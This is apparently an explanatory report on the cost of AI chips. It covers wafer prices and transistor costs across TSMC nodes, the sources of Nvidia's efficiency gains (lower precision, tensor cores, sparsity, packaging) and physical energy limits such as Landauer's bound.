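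TSMC claimed that N5 would make logic 1.84 times as dense as N7, but Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, report that the real figure was about 1.52. With the wafer price rising from $10,000 to $16,000, an N5 transistor would be 13% cheaper than an N7 transistor at the claimed density, but is 5% more expensive at the measured density. Patel and Ahmad also put the rise in wafer price from N5 to N3E at about 35%, which turns the table's 4% saving for a mixed chip into a 4% cost increase.

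The cost model in *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the same weakness. It estimates that a foundry would charge $233 for a chip made at 7nm and $238 for the same chip at 5nm, so the cost per transistor hardly changes. According to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*, the chip was a hypothetical 5nm version of a 16nm Nvidia GPU, with 90.7 billion transistors instead of 15 billion in the same area. This sixfold increase is slightly more than TSMC's claims for logic imply, even though much of a GPU isn't logic. CSET's two wafer prices imply that density rose 1.78-fold between 7nm and 5nm. If density rose only 1.52-fold, the 5nm chip would have cost about 20% more than the 7nm one.

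A longer comparison suggests that "flat since 28nm" is a little too pessimistic for logic. The reported wafer price rose tenfold, from $3,000 for 28nm in 2014 to $30,000 for N2 in 2025. TSMC's stated gains in logic density from N16 to N2P multiply to 10.6, excluding the step from 28nm to N16. If that step doubled the density, logic transistors became about 7% cheaper a year. If it quadrupled the density, which Or-Bach thought was out of reach, they became 12% cheaper a year. Both rates are far below 20–30% a year, and the cost per transistor fell more slowly for chips with a lot of SRAM.

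*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI die costs about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, the node after N2. Bajarin, whose firm sells research to investors, is more confident of the direction than of the amounts. His caution is reasonable, since CSET's model puts even the selling price at only $2.60 per billion at N5. The reported wafer prices and TSMC's chip densities give a 1.7-fold rise from N5 to A16, somewhat less than Bajarin's doubling. Both estimates of the rise depend on guesses about A16, which was not yet in production when Bajarin wrote.

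### Why wafers became so expensive

According to the trade site SemiWiki, the old rule of thumb was that a new node put twice as many transistors on a wafer that cost only 15% more, so each transistor became more than 40% cheaper. The rule stopped holding when the lines on a chip became too fine for the light used to print them.

The minimum spacing between lines that a lithography machine can print in one pass depends on the wavelength of its light. Once designs needed tighter spacing, factories split the pattern for a single layer between two masks and had to expose and etch the wafer twice. Some layers later needed more passes. Each pass takes time on expensive machines and adds another chance of a defect.

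Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193, so it can print many of these layers in one pass. But an EUV machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware, and Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate* puts the newest type, which prints even finer lines, at $300–400 million. By N3, TSMC was double-patterning even some EUV layers. Patel and Ahmad count about 25 EUV layers in the first version of N3, almost twice as many as in N5. N3E needs only 19 because TSMC spaced some of the wiring further apart, giving up some density to make the wafer cheaper and easier to produce.

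A16 adds another set of steps. Its power wires run behind the transistors, which leaves more room for signal wires in front. To build them, TSMC bonds the finished wafer face down to a second wafer, grinds the silicon down to a few micrometres and lays new metal on the exposed back.

More steps need more machines, and machines account for about 80% of the cost of building a fab. Rock's law is an old industry observation that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. In TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*, Gelsinger says the cost has risen from around $10 billion to $20 billion. Fabs have also grown, so cost per unit of capacity is a better measure. Patel and Ahmad calculate that each unit of monthly wafer capacity at TSMC's Arizona site costs 38–55% more for N3 than for N5. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $16 billion at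 N5 and $28–30 billion at N2 and A16, partly because the transistors have a new structure and factories can reuse fewer of their old machines.

Bajarin's figures come to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300–10,000 at N2 when spread over five years of full production. The extra $4,000–4,700 is about a third of the reported $14,000 rise in the wafer price. Materials, energy, labour and TSMC's profit must account for the rest.

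### Memory cells and large dies

Wafer prices matter more now that part of the chip has stopped shrinking. Patel and Ahmad give the area of TSMC's smallest SRAM cell as 0.021 square micrometres at N5. The first version of N3 made the cell 5% smaller, but N3E returned to the N5 size because the smaller cell had hurt yields. Moving a block of SRAM from N5 to N3E therefore cost a designer more without making it any smaller.

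SRAM cells have shrunk a little since Or-Bach wrote in his later article that they had stopped shrinking at 5nm. TSMC reports about 38 million bits per square millimetre for N2, while Patel and Ahmad's estimate for N5 works out at about 33 million. That would be a gain of roughly 14% in five years, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Designers can work around this slow scaling by splitting a processor into several dies and leaving the memory on an older node, but they then pay more for packaging.

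Large dies suffer more from defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that escape them is

*yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)*

A yield of 60% on an 800-square-millimetre AI die, the figure used in the opening section, implies 0.064 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, a 100-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 94%. If a new node starts with twice as many defects, the small die's yield falls to 88%, which raises the cost of working silicon by about 7%. The large die's yield falls to 36%, and its cost rises by two-thirds. Makers of AI chips reduce the loss by switching off faulty units and selling the rest of the die, so the actual cost increase is smaller than calculated here. It also shrinks as engineers learn to prevent defects.

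Stacked memory has a similar problem. If each of twelve layers in a stack has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, only 78% of the stacks work.

### The price rises of 2026

TSMC's cost of making a wafer and the price it charges can change independently. About 36% of TSMC's revenue from 2004 to 2018 was operating profit, according to a SemiWiki review of CSET's method. TSMC set the $30,000 price of an N2 wafer to maximise profit, according to a Korean press report relayed by Wccftech.

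Prices on old nodes help separate the effect of scarcity from that of more complex manufacturing. Producing a 28nm wafer requires no new machines or extra patterning steps in 2026 compared with 2020, and factories have usually paid off the equipment by then. A price rise on such a node must therefore come mainly from scarcity or from general costs such as wages and energy.

TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* relays a July 2026 Nikkei Asia report that TSMC would raise prices for 7nm and newer nodes by 5–10% in 2027. Customers who ordered more than they had forecast might pay another 10–15%, and prices for the 12nm, 16nm and 28nm nodes could also rise by up to 10%. By November, foundries were telling Taiwanese chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). The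 research firm TrendForce forecast increases of 5–20% across the industry, with the steepest on 200-millimetre wafers, which come from some of the oldest production lines. It attributed the increases to higher manufacturing costs and to tight capacity caused by AI and server demand.

Memory prices have risen far more. In July 2026 TechSpot reported that Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix had quintupled their prices since the previous year. Production costs can't have risen fivefold in that time, so nearly all of the increase is due to scarcity. Memory prices affect the cost of AI hardware more than transistor prices do. Nvidia's B200 contains about $900 worth of processor dies and $2,900 worth of memory, by the estimates given earlier. A 30% rise in transistor costs would add $270 to its production cost, while a doubling of memory prices would add $2,900. However, the B200 uses high-bandwidth memory,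 which is sold under separate contracts, so the price of that memory may not follow the general rise.

New capacity should bring memory prices down, but slowly. TechSpot's experts expected current market conditions to last until at least 2028, and SK Hynix expected DRAM to stay short into the next decade. Memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who fear one sign longer contracts. For processors, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, found that company leaders consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on building more AI computing. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reports that TSMC plans to expand N2 and A16 capacity by 70% a year through 2028. Competition could also lower prices. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*, notes that Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry,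 aims to undercut TSMC and Samsung at 2nm.

Even if scarcity ended completely, transistor costs would not fall as fast as they once did. With N3 wafers at $20,000, TSMC would have to sell N2 wafers for $23,000, or 23% below the reported price, for a transistor to cost the same on both nodes. It could probably afford that. If profit is 36% of the N2 price, in line with the historical average, a wafer costs TSMC about $19,200. Selling at that cost would make a transistor 17% cheaper than on N3. Under the old rule of thumb, transistors became more than 40% cheaper at every node, and the foundry still made a profit. The profit share for N2 could be higher than the historical average, which would leave more room for a price cut, but TSMC could make such a cut only once.

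### When a dearer transistor still pays

Buyers keep moving to new nodes even when the transistors cost more, because the new transistors work better. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* points out that if A16 raises density by only 7%, two years of ordinary inflation is enough to make its transistors more expensive, yet designers are adopting it. TSMC states that N2P uses 36% less power than N3E at the same speed, or runs 18% faster at the same power.

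The hypothetical chip from the opening section cost $40,000 over its life, including $1,000 for the processor die and $5,000 for electricity and cooling. Transistors that cost 30% more would add $300. If the processor die uses half of the power, with memory and the rest of the server using the other half, cutting the die's power use by 36% would save $900.

Using the improvement for speed is worth much more. The same $40,000 system does up to 18% more work, so the cost per operation falls by as much as 15%, even after the extra $300. Programs slowed by memory access would gain less, and Nvidia could raise its price to keep some of the benefit. By the same calculation, A16's smaller speed gain of 8–10% still outweighs the 36% higher cost of its die.

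This calculation works because the die is a small part of an AI system's cost. In a cheap household device, the chip has to be worth its cost almost entirely on its own, and extra speed may be worth nothing. Flamm described makers of low-volume chips staying on old nodes for this reason. Masks and design are also cheaper on those nodes. As other customers stay on old nodes, AI companies have to pay a larger share of the cost of each new one. Bajarin thinks that without AI, rising costs would have drastically slowed the move to the newest nodes or even forced a pause. On that view, further shrinkage depends on AI companies continuing to earn enough to pay for it.

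Better transistors alone can't explain how much more efficient computing has become. SemiWiki reports that TSMC claims a more than 140-fold improvement in energy-efficient computing from 28nm to N2. Multiplying TSMC's stated power savings for each step from N16 to N2P gives only about a 7.5-fold improvement. For transistors to explain the rest, the step from 28nm to N16 would have had to supply a factor of 19, far more than any later step achieved, so most of that factor probably came from changes in circuit and chip design.

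## Which engineering changes produced the gains

Nvidia's leading data-centre chip became about a thousand times as fast at running AI models in ten years, a trend called Huang's law after the company's chief executive. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) attributes a factor of only 2.5 to better manufacturing and the rest to numbers stored in fewer bits, instructions that each perform more operations, and circuits that skip zeros. The figures compare peak speeds and come from the company that sells the chips, where Dally is chief scientist.

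### From a thousandfold to five-thousandfold

Dally's chart starts in 2012 with the K20X, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and ends with the H100, which performed 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the chart to the B200, which performed 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100, ten years | K20X to B200, twelve years |
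|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 |
| Larger silicon area | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the charted speeds | 1,015 | 5,076 |

A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. Shorter number formats account for four of them, complex instructions for 3.6, the manufacturing process for 1.3 and sparsity for one.

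The fivefold gain in the last step, from the H100 to the B200, came from a different mix of changes. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones contributed a factor of 2, putting two dies in one package another 2, and manufacturing 1.2. Complex instructions and sparsity added no further gain. At 8 bits the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but it has two large dies instead of one, so each die is only about 25% faster.

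Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of 4 to the gain in peak speed, and sparsity contributed a factor of 2. Without those two factors, the twelve-year gain is about 630-fold, or 71% a year. This is close to the independent estimate by Del Sozzo and colleagues, who found 69% a year for the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips. They object to Huang's law because it mixes precisions, which they say nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They also consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter.

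Real programs gained less than Dally's chart suggests. The chart shows the A100 of 2020 as ten times as fast as the V100 of 2017, but *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that the A100 ran six standard AI programs only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. The comparison is a little unfair, since a factor of 4 in the chart comes from 8-bit numbers and sparsity. Still, none of the programs reached even the remaining factor of 2.5, because parts of every program wait for memory.

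The chart leaves out gains from software. Dally reports that better software alone made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests within two and a half years.

### Fewer bits per number

A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Dally reports that on an old 45nm process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, about a fifteenth as much. The 8-bit circuit is also about a twelfth of the size. Both ratios are close to the factor of 16 that he credits to the move from 32 bits to 8.

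The next halving, from 8 bits to 4, brought only another factor of 2 by his account. The resources needed to store and move a number are proportional to its bits, and as multipliers shrink, storage and movement take up more of the chip. If later halvings also bring a factor of 2 each, going from 4 bits to 1 would add a factor of 4, compared with 32 from the halvings so far.

Using fewer bits per number also reduces the load on memory. Between the H100 and the B200, memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, from 3.4 to 8 terabytes per second, while peak speed rose fivefold. Because each number takes half the space, the B200 can still fetch nearly as many numbers per operation as the H100 could. Once precision stops falling, designers will need faster memory hardware to fetch more numbers per second.

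Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Engineers therefore give each small block of numbers its own scale factor, so that a block of tiny values and a block of large ones can both use the full range of 4-bit values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, works this way. In an experimental Nvidia chip with one scale factor for each block of 16 to 64 numbers, scaling increased energy use by only 0.8%.

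Spacing the 16 values of a 4-bit number differently can also improve accuracy. With evenly spaced integers, errors on small values reach up to 33% in Dally's example. If each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, the worst error falls to 9%. Multiplying two numbers then only requires adding their exponents, though adding two numbers gets harder. Such formats could make 4 bits accurate enough for more tasks, but they don't reduce the number of bits.

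### Running and training models at 4 bits and below

Low precision is easier to use for inference, which means running a finished model, than for training. *TernaryLM* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that engineers can compress trained models to 8 or 4 bits with little loss of quality. Nvidia's experimental chip ran BERT, a small language model from 2018, at 4 bits with negligible loss of accuracy.

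The same chip reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure, but Nvidia measured this with half the inputs set to zero and the chip at its lowest voltage. At that voltage, the clock runs at about 150 megahertz instead of 1,760. A data centre that ran its chips this slowly would save electricity but need almost twelve times as much silicon for the same work, and silicon, with its memory and packaging, costs far more than power.

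Training is harder because it adjusts a model in millions of tiny steps, and rounding can erase a step or push it in the wrong direction. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications. One computes the layer's output, and the other two calculate how its inputs and its weights (the numbers the model learns) should change. If the rounding errors in those two are biased in one direction, they accumulate over a long run. One remedy is to round at random, so that 0.3 becomes 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. This makes the average correct but each result noisier. Another is to mix the values in a block before rounding, which spreads out any extreme value that would otherwise set the scale for the whole block.

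*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) combines these methods and reports the first 4-bit training of a model with billions of weights on several trillion tokens (word fragments). Accuracy was comparable to 8-bit training. According to the paper, 4-bit arithmetic is two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic and uses half the memory.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested which of the methods are necessary. They trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights on a trillion tokens and compared the results with 16-bit runs. They compared training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. With their best recipe, the final loss was less than 1.2% higher than in 16-bit for the smaller model and less than 0.81% higher for the larger. With earlier Nvidia methods, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage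 points wider, respectively.

All those runs kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Many published 4-bit methods have only had short trials on small models, so their success is weak evidence that they would work in a full training run.

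The 16-bit layers reduce the gain. If each layer does equal work and every halving of precision doubles the speed, moving 85% of a network from 8 bits to 4 and leaving 15% at 16 bits makes training 1.4 times as fast as an all-8-bit run, instead of twice as fast. On the B300, whose 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, the same mixture makes training 1.7 times as fast. The developer also has to accept the slightly higher loss or train longer to offset it.

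The evidence for going below 4 bits comes from smaller models. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) reviews several studies, including one that trained models of up to 3.9 billion weights with ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. Another study, ParetoQ, compared 1 to 4 bits on models of up to 8 billion weights. Its best results came from spending about 90% of the training budget at full precision and switching to few bits at the end, and models at 2 bits or fewer needed more training data. On that evidence, going below 4 bits could make inference cheaper but leave most of the cost of training unchanged.

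### More work per instruction

A processor uses energy to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it works on. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules on the 45nm process. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes to overhead. The overhead is even higher in a general-purpose processor, which also reorders instructions and predicts which ones come next.

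Tensor cores spread each instruction's overhead over a whole block of arithmetic. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices in one step, which takes 64 multiply-adds. Dally gives 110 picojoules for the arithmetic in such an instruction and the same 30 for overhead. Each multiply-add therefore uses about 2.2 picojoules, compared with 31.5 before. This 14-fold reduction is close to the 12.5-fold one in his breakdown.

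The arithmetic in the 8-bit version takes 160 picojoules, so overhead is down to 16% of the total. Removing that overhead would let the same energy do only 1.2 times as much work, so cutting overhead can't produce another gain close to the original one.

### Skipping zeros

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero and contribute little. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip half of a network's weights if at least two in every group of four neighbouring weights are exactly zero. Engineers set the smallest weights to zero and usually retrain the model to recover its accuracy. The chip then does half the multiplications, which doubles its peak speed.

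Developers get the doubling only if they have prepared a model in this way. Del Sozzo and colleagues exclude it from their main trends so that the trends stay relevant to a wider range of programs. The H100 rating used earlier for price-performance, 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, also excludes it. Making existing sparsity easier to use could therefore bring savings on chips that buyers already own.

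Dally proposes going further by zeroing more than half of the weights and skipping zeros among the values passed between layers. Keeping only one weight in four could double peak speed again. But each round of removal leaves weights that matter more, so accuracy gets harder to preserve.

### The case for software and architecture

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that software, algorithms and chip architecture can take over from shrinking transistors as a source of performance gains. Its best-known example is a four-line Python program that multiplies two matrices. According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, rewriting the program in C made it 47 times as fast. Dividing the work among processor cores and using the chip's special instructions made it almost 63,000 times as fast as the original on the same hardware.

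Decades of rapid progress in chips had let programmers ignore such waste. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives another example. If programmers adapt existing code twenty times in succession, each time at 80% efficiency, the final program is about 1% efficient.

Better software can't speed up most AI computing this much. Its core operation is also matrix multiplication, but Nvidia's engineers have been tuning it for years. Training runs already reach 20–70% of the hardware's peak speed, so perfect software could make them only 1.4 to 5 times as fast on the same arithmetic. Larger savings have to come from better algorithms that do less arithmetic.

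AI also suits the approach because a few companies run nearly identical programs on enormous numbers of chips, so even a small improvement justifies a lot of engineering. But in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns, rather than steady as they were in the past.

### The limits of specialised chips

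Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much of the progress in specialised chips came from specialisation and how much from better transistors. From the data sheets of 1,612 general processors and 1,001 GPUs, they modelled how many transistors a chip of a given size and node holds, how fast these switch, and how many can run at once within its power limit. They then calculated

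*return on specialisation = measured gain ÷ gain that the better transistors alone would explain*

Chips built only for mining Bitcoin became 510 times as fast per unit of area between 2012 and 2016. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7. The best video-decoding chips processed 64 times as many pixels per second as the oldest one, but design contributed a factor below 1, which means the newer chips made slightly worse use of their transistors. In computer games, GPUs delivered four to six times as many frames per second after six years, and design contributed a factor of between 1 (no gain) and about 1.4.

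The large gains came from changing the type of chip. Bitcoin miners moved from general processors to graphics chips (GPUs), then to reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, and finally to chips that could only mine. These changes made mining about 600,000 times as fast, but after that, most further progress came from better transistors. Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip design, explains that the mining calculation never changes, so there are few ways left to improve the chip's design. GPUs improve mainly by running more units in parallel, which requires more transistors.

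Neural networks did better in the study, where design improved their performance on FPGAs up to sixfold within a few years, though not among the very fastest chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected returns to level off as the field matured. They projected that by the end of transistor scaling, performance would improve by another factor of 2.1 to 3.4 for neural networks on FPGAs and 1.4 to 2.5 for games on GPUs. The lower figures apply if each improvement in the transistors brings a smaller gain than the one before, and the higher figures apply if gains stay proportional to those improvements.

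Those projections are now partly out of date. They were based on 5nm being the last node, but the industry has since moved to N3 and N2. The AI data covered four years of FPGA designs and no tensor cores, and the largest later gains came partly from changing the calculation to use numbers with fewer bits. Bitcoin miners can't do that because every bit of their answer has to be right.

Dally credits manufacturing with a 2.5-fold gain and Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit it with a 307-fold gain, partly because they count different things. The scaling estimates in *Defying Moore* imply that between 16nm and 5nm, transistors became 5.3 times as dense and 2.5 times as fast, which together would allow 13 times as much arithmetic from the same area. But power per transistor fell only threefold, so a chip limited by heat could use only part of that gain. Dally's figure is close to this energy saving, whereas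 Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit manufacturing with the extra transistors that designers use.

Crediting manufacturing with the full factor of 13 would leave a factor of 77 for everything else in Dally's thousandfold gain. Shorter numbers and sparsity supply a factor of 32 of that, leaving only 2.4 for complex instructions instead of 12.5. This is a rough bound, since Nvidia started from 28nm and the H100 runs into its power limit. But tensor cores take up space, and Nvidia could add so many of them because transistors had shrunk. If density stops rising, part of the gain Dally credits to design will stop too.

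*Defying Moore* argues the opposite. It models AI programs as a mixture of work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. With bandwidth unchanged, moving a chip from 12nm to 3nm speeds up the arithmetic 14.5-fold but a typical language model at most 2.9-fold. The gain from 7nm to 3nm is 1.45-fold. A simulated 12nm chip called Galileo, which omits GPU features unnecessary for AI, outperformed the 7nm A100 and the 5nm H100.

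Nobody has shown that result on a manufactured chip, and a designer can remove unneeded features only once. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt reports Dally's view that GPUs are already as efficient as dedicated chips. Dally's low figure for instruction overhead supports his view on energy, but it doesn't cover silicon area, where *Defying Moore* finds much of the waste, such as oversized storage for numbers in use.

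### Larger packages

A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, and each of the B200's two dies is about as large as that limit allows. Nvidia joins them with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for programs to treat them as one chip. The B300 of 2025 has the same layout, and in March of that year Nvidia announced plans for packages with four such dies in 2027.

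A second die doubles the speed but needs its own silicon, memory and power, so production cost per operation hardly falls. Dally reports that energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold while speed rose 5,000-fold, so the chip's power use must have risen about fourfold. Buyers can still pay less per operation if the seller doesn't double the price, and a B200 at $30,000–40,000 costs less than two H100s at $26,000 each. That saving comes out of the seller's margin or from spreading fixed costs.

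Packaging can lower production cost by allowing smaller dies. At the defect rate used earlier, cutting each of the B200's dies in half would raise the yield from 60% to 77% and save about $200 of the $900 they cost. But packaging and its failures already cost about $2,100, and connecting two more dies would add to that.

### Stacking and memory closer to the processor

Stacking dies shortens the wires between them, but it doesn't make transistors cheaper. Each layer is still made on a separate wafer, and bonding the layers adds cost and failures. Flash memory is different because its makers build many layers in shared steps. Stacked processors are also harder to cool, since two active layers produce twice the heat under the same surface.

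Stacking dies can save money when it lets designers make each part on the cheapest suitable node. AMD's MI350 accelerators, released in 2025, place 3nm computing dies on 6nm base dies that hold cache memory and connections. The SRAM used for cache barely shrinks at newer nodes, so making it at 6nm takes little extra area. Moving a part to a cheaper node produces a one-time saving.

The distance to memory matters because fetching data from far away takes much more energy than arithmetic. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Fetching one such number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the circuit, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from separate memory chips. Designers can reduce the energy used for fetching at almost no production cost by arranging a calculation so that the chip uses each number many times before discarding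 it.

High-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor, already makes up almost half the B200's production cost. Dally has proposed placing memory directly on top of the processor, which would further shorten the distance data travels. This would raise performance first, and would lower the cost of an operation only for programs that now spend much of their time waiting for data.

### Optical links and whole racks

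Large models need many chips at once. Dally estimated in 2023 that a single copy of GPT-4 took up 20 GPUs, which must exchange partial results at every layer. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack, each with a link of 1.8 terabytes per second, twice the H100's rate. Some switches in Nvidia's networks also add up results on the way, so each GPU has less to send.

The rack's peak speed, 1.4 million trillion 4-bit operations per second, is simply 72 times that of a B200. Its switches and cables add cost but no arithmetic, so they justify their cost only by keeping the GPUs busy. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as 30 times as fast at inference as its predecessor, although peak speed rose only fivefold. The remaining factor of six would have to come from less waiting, better software and a favourable choice of test. A well-connected rack can lower the cost of useful work, but only until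 its chips are busy all the time.

Copper cables can carry the fast signals between AI chips only a few metres, so larger groups of chips need optical links. Google has connected its TPUs through optical switches for several generations, and a group of the newest TPUs contains 9,216 chips. In March 2025 Nvidia announced switches with the optical parts built into the package, which uses less power than separate plug-in modules. Lasers and optical parts still cost more than copper over short distances. Optical links mainly let a larger system work as one, though building the optics into the package can lower running costs where a network needs them anyway.

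Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to bring another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency. At the pace of the previous twelve years, engineers would use up that gain in about four years. He expects more from smaller and more specialised models, which could improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100.

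## Physical limits and the forecasts built on them

Dally's tenfold gain is one engineer's judgement of what designers will find next. A more general approach is to calculate from physics how many operations a chip could ever perform on one joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. These estimates range from about 50 times to several million times what chips achieve now, depending mainly on whether they assume today's kind of circuit.

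### The energy limit for today's kind of chip

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, which represents each bit as electric charge. Whenever a CMOS circuit changes a bit, it charges or discharges a transistor and the wire attached to it, and the energy turns into heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the least heat such a circuit could give off per operation.

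They considered five ways of losing energy and kept two. Storing bits costs little. Current also flows briefly from the supply straight to ground when a gate switches, but this adds at most half to the total. Leakage looked more serious. At the rate typical of older transistors, the 80 billion in an H100 would lose 520 watts while doing nothing. The fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s leak so little that the same loss would be about a hundredth of a watt. That leaves switching transistors and charging wires:

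*energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)*

| Quantity, for one 4-bit operation | Best case | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates for a reliable switch |
| Number of switches | 30 | 3,000 | A bare multiplier; the same with heavy overhead |
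| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | A tenth of today's value; today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the width of a transistor |
| Number of wires | 30 | 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts | Lowest practical value; industry roadmap |

The range for the number of switches is wide because real chips contain much more than multipliers. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and a tenth of them might switch in one clock cycle. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a 16-bit multiplier alone needs.

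Voltage is the biggest factor in how much energy the wires use because that energy rises with the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its on and off states would then differ so little that correcting the errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved.

A chip would perform about 2 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule if every quantity took its worst value, and about 10¹⁸ if every quantity took its best. Neither extreme is likely, so Ho and colleagues drew random combinations from the ranges and calculated the result for each. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

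To compare this with existing chips, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could improve 207-fold. One standard deviation in the simulation is a factor of about five in either direction, close to the range of 50 to 1,000 in their summary. Under their assumptions, there is about a one-in-three chance that the limit lies outside such a range.

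The squared relationship holds for a bare multiplier but not for a whole chip. The B300, for which Del Sozzo and colleagues give a power rating of 1,100 watts, shows how much this matters:

| Chip and precision | Operations per joule | Central estimate of the limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207-fold |
| B300, 16-bit | 2.0 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 140-fold |
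| B300, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 290-fold |
| B300, 4-bit | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 370-fold |

The B300 has less room to improve than the H100 at 16 bits but more at 4 bits. Moving from 16 bits to 4 makes the B300 about six times as fast instead of 16 times, because a chip also spends energy on control and on moving data. Reaching the 4-bit limit would require removing most of that overhead, which designers may not be able to do without making the chip too specialised to be useful.

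### Landauer's limit

A much higher ceiling follows from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

*1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules*

One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, rounds this to 3 × 10²⁰ and converts it into operations. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought adds two more erasures for intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's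 chips perform 10¹³ operations per joule, so the limit is 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten).

Forethought's assumed efficiency for today's chips is a little too high for 8-bit arithmetic. A B300 performs 4.1 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, which is 6.9 orders of magnitude below the physical limit. Its 4-bit figure of 1.3 × 10¹³ is close to Forethought's, but the limit is also higher for 4-bit operations because each would erase only about half as many bits, so the gap is still 6.7 orders of magnitude.

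The assumption of ten erasures is much more generous. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has 28 small logic units, and nearly all of them put out less information than they take in. Each loses roughly a bit, so a 4-bit multiplication erases two or three dozen bits. An 8-bit multiplier has about four times as many units and would erase around a hundred. To erase only ten, engineers would have to build most of the circuit so that it loses no information, and ordinary logic isn't built that way.

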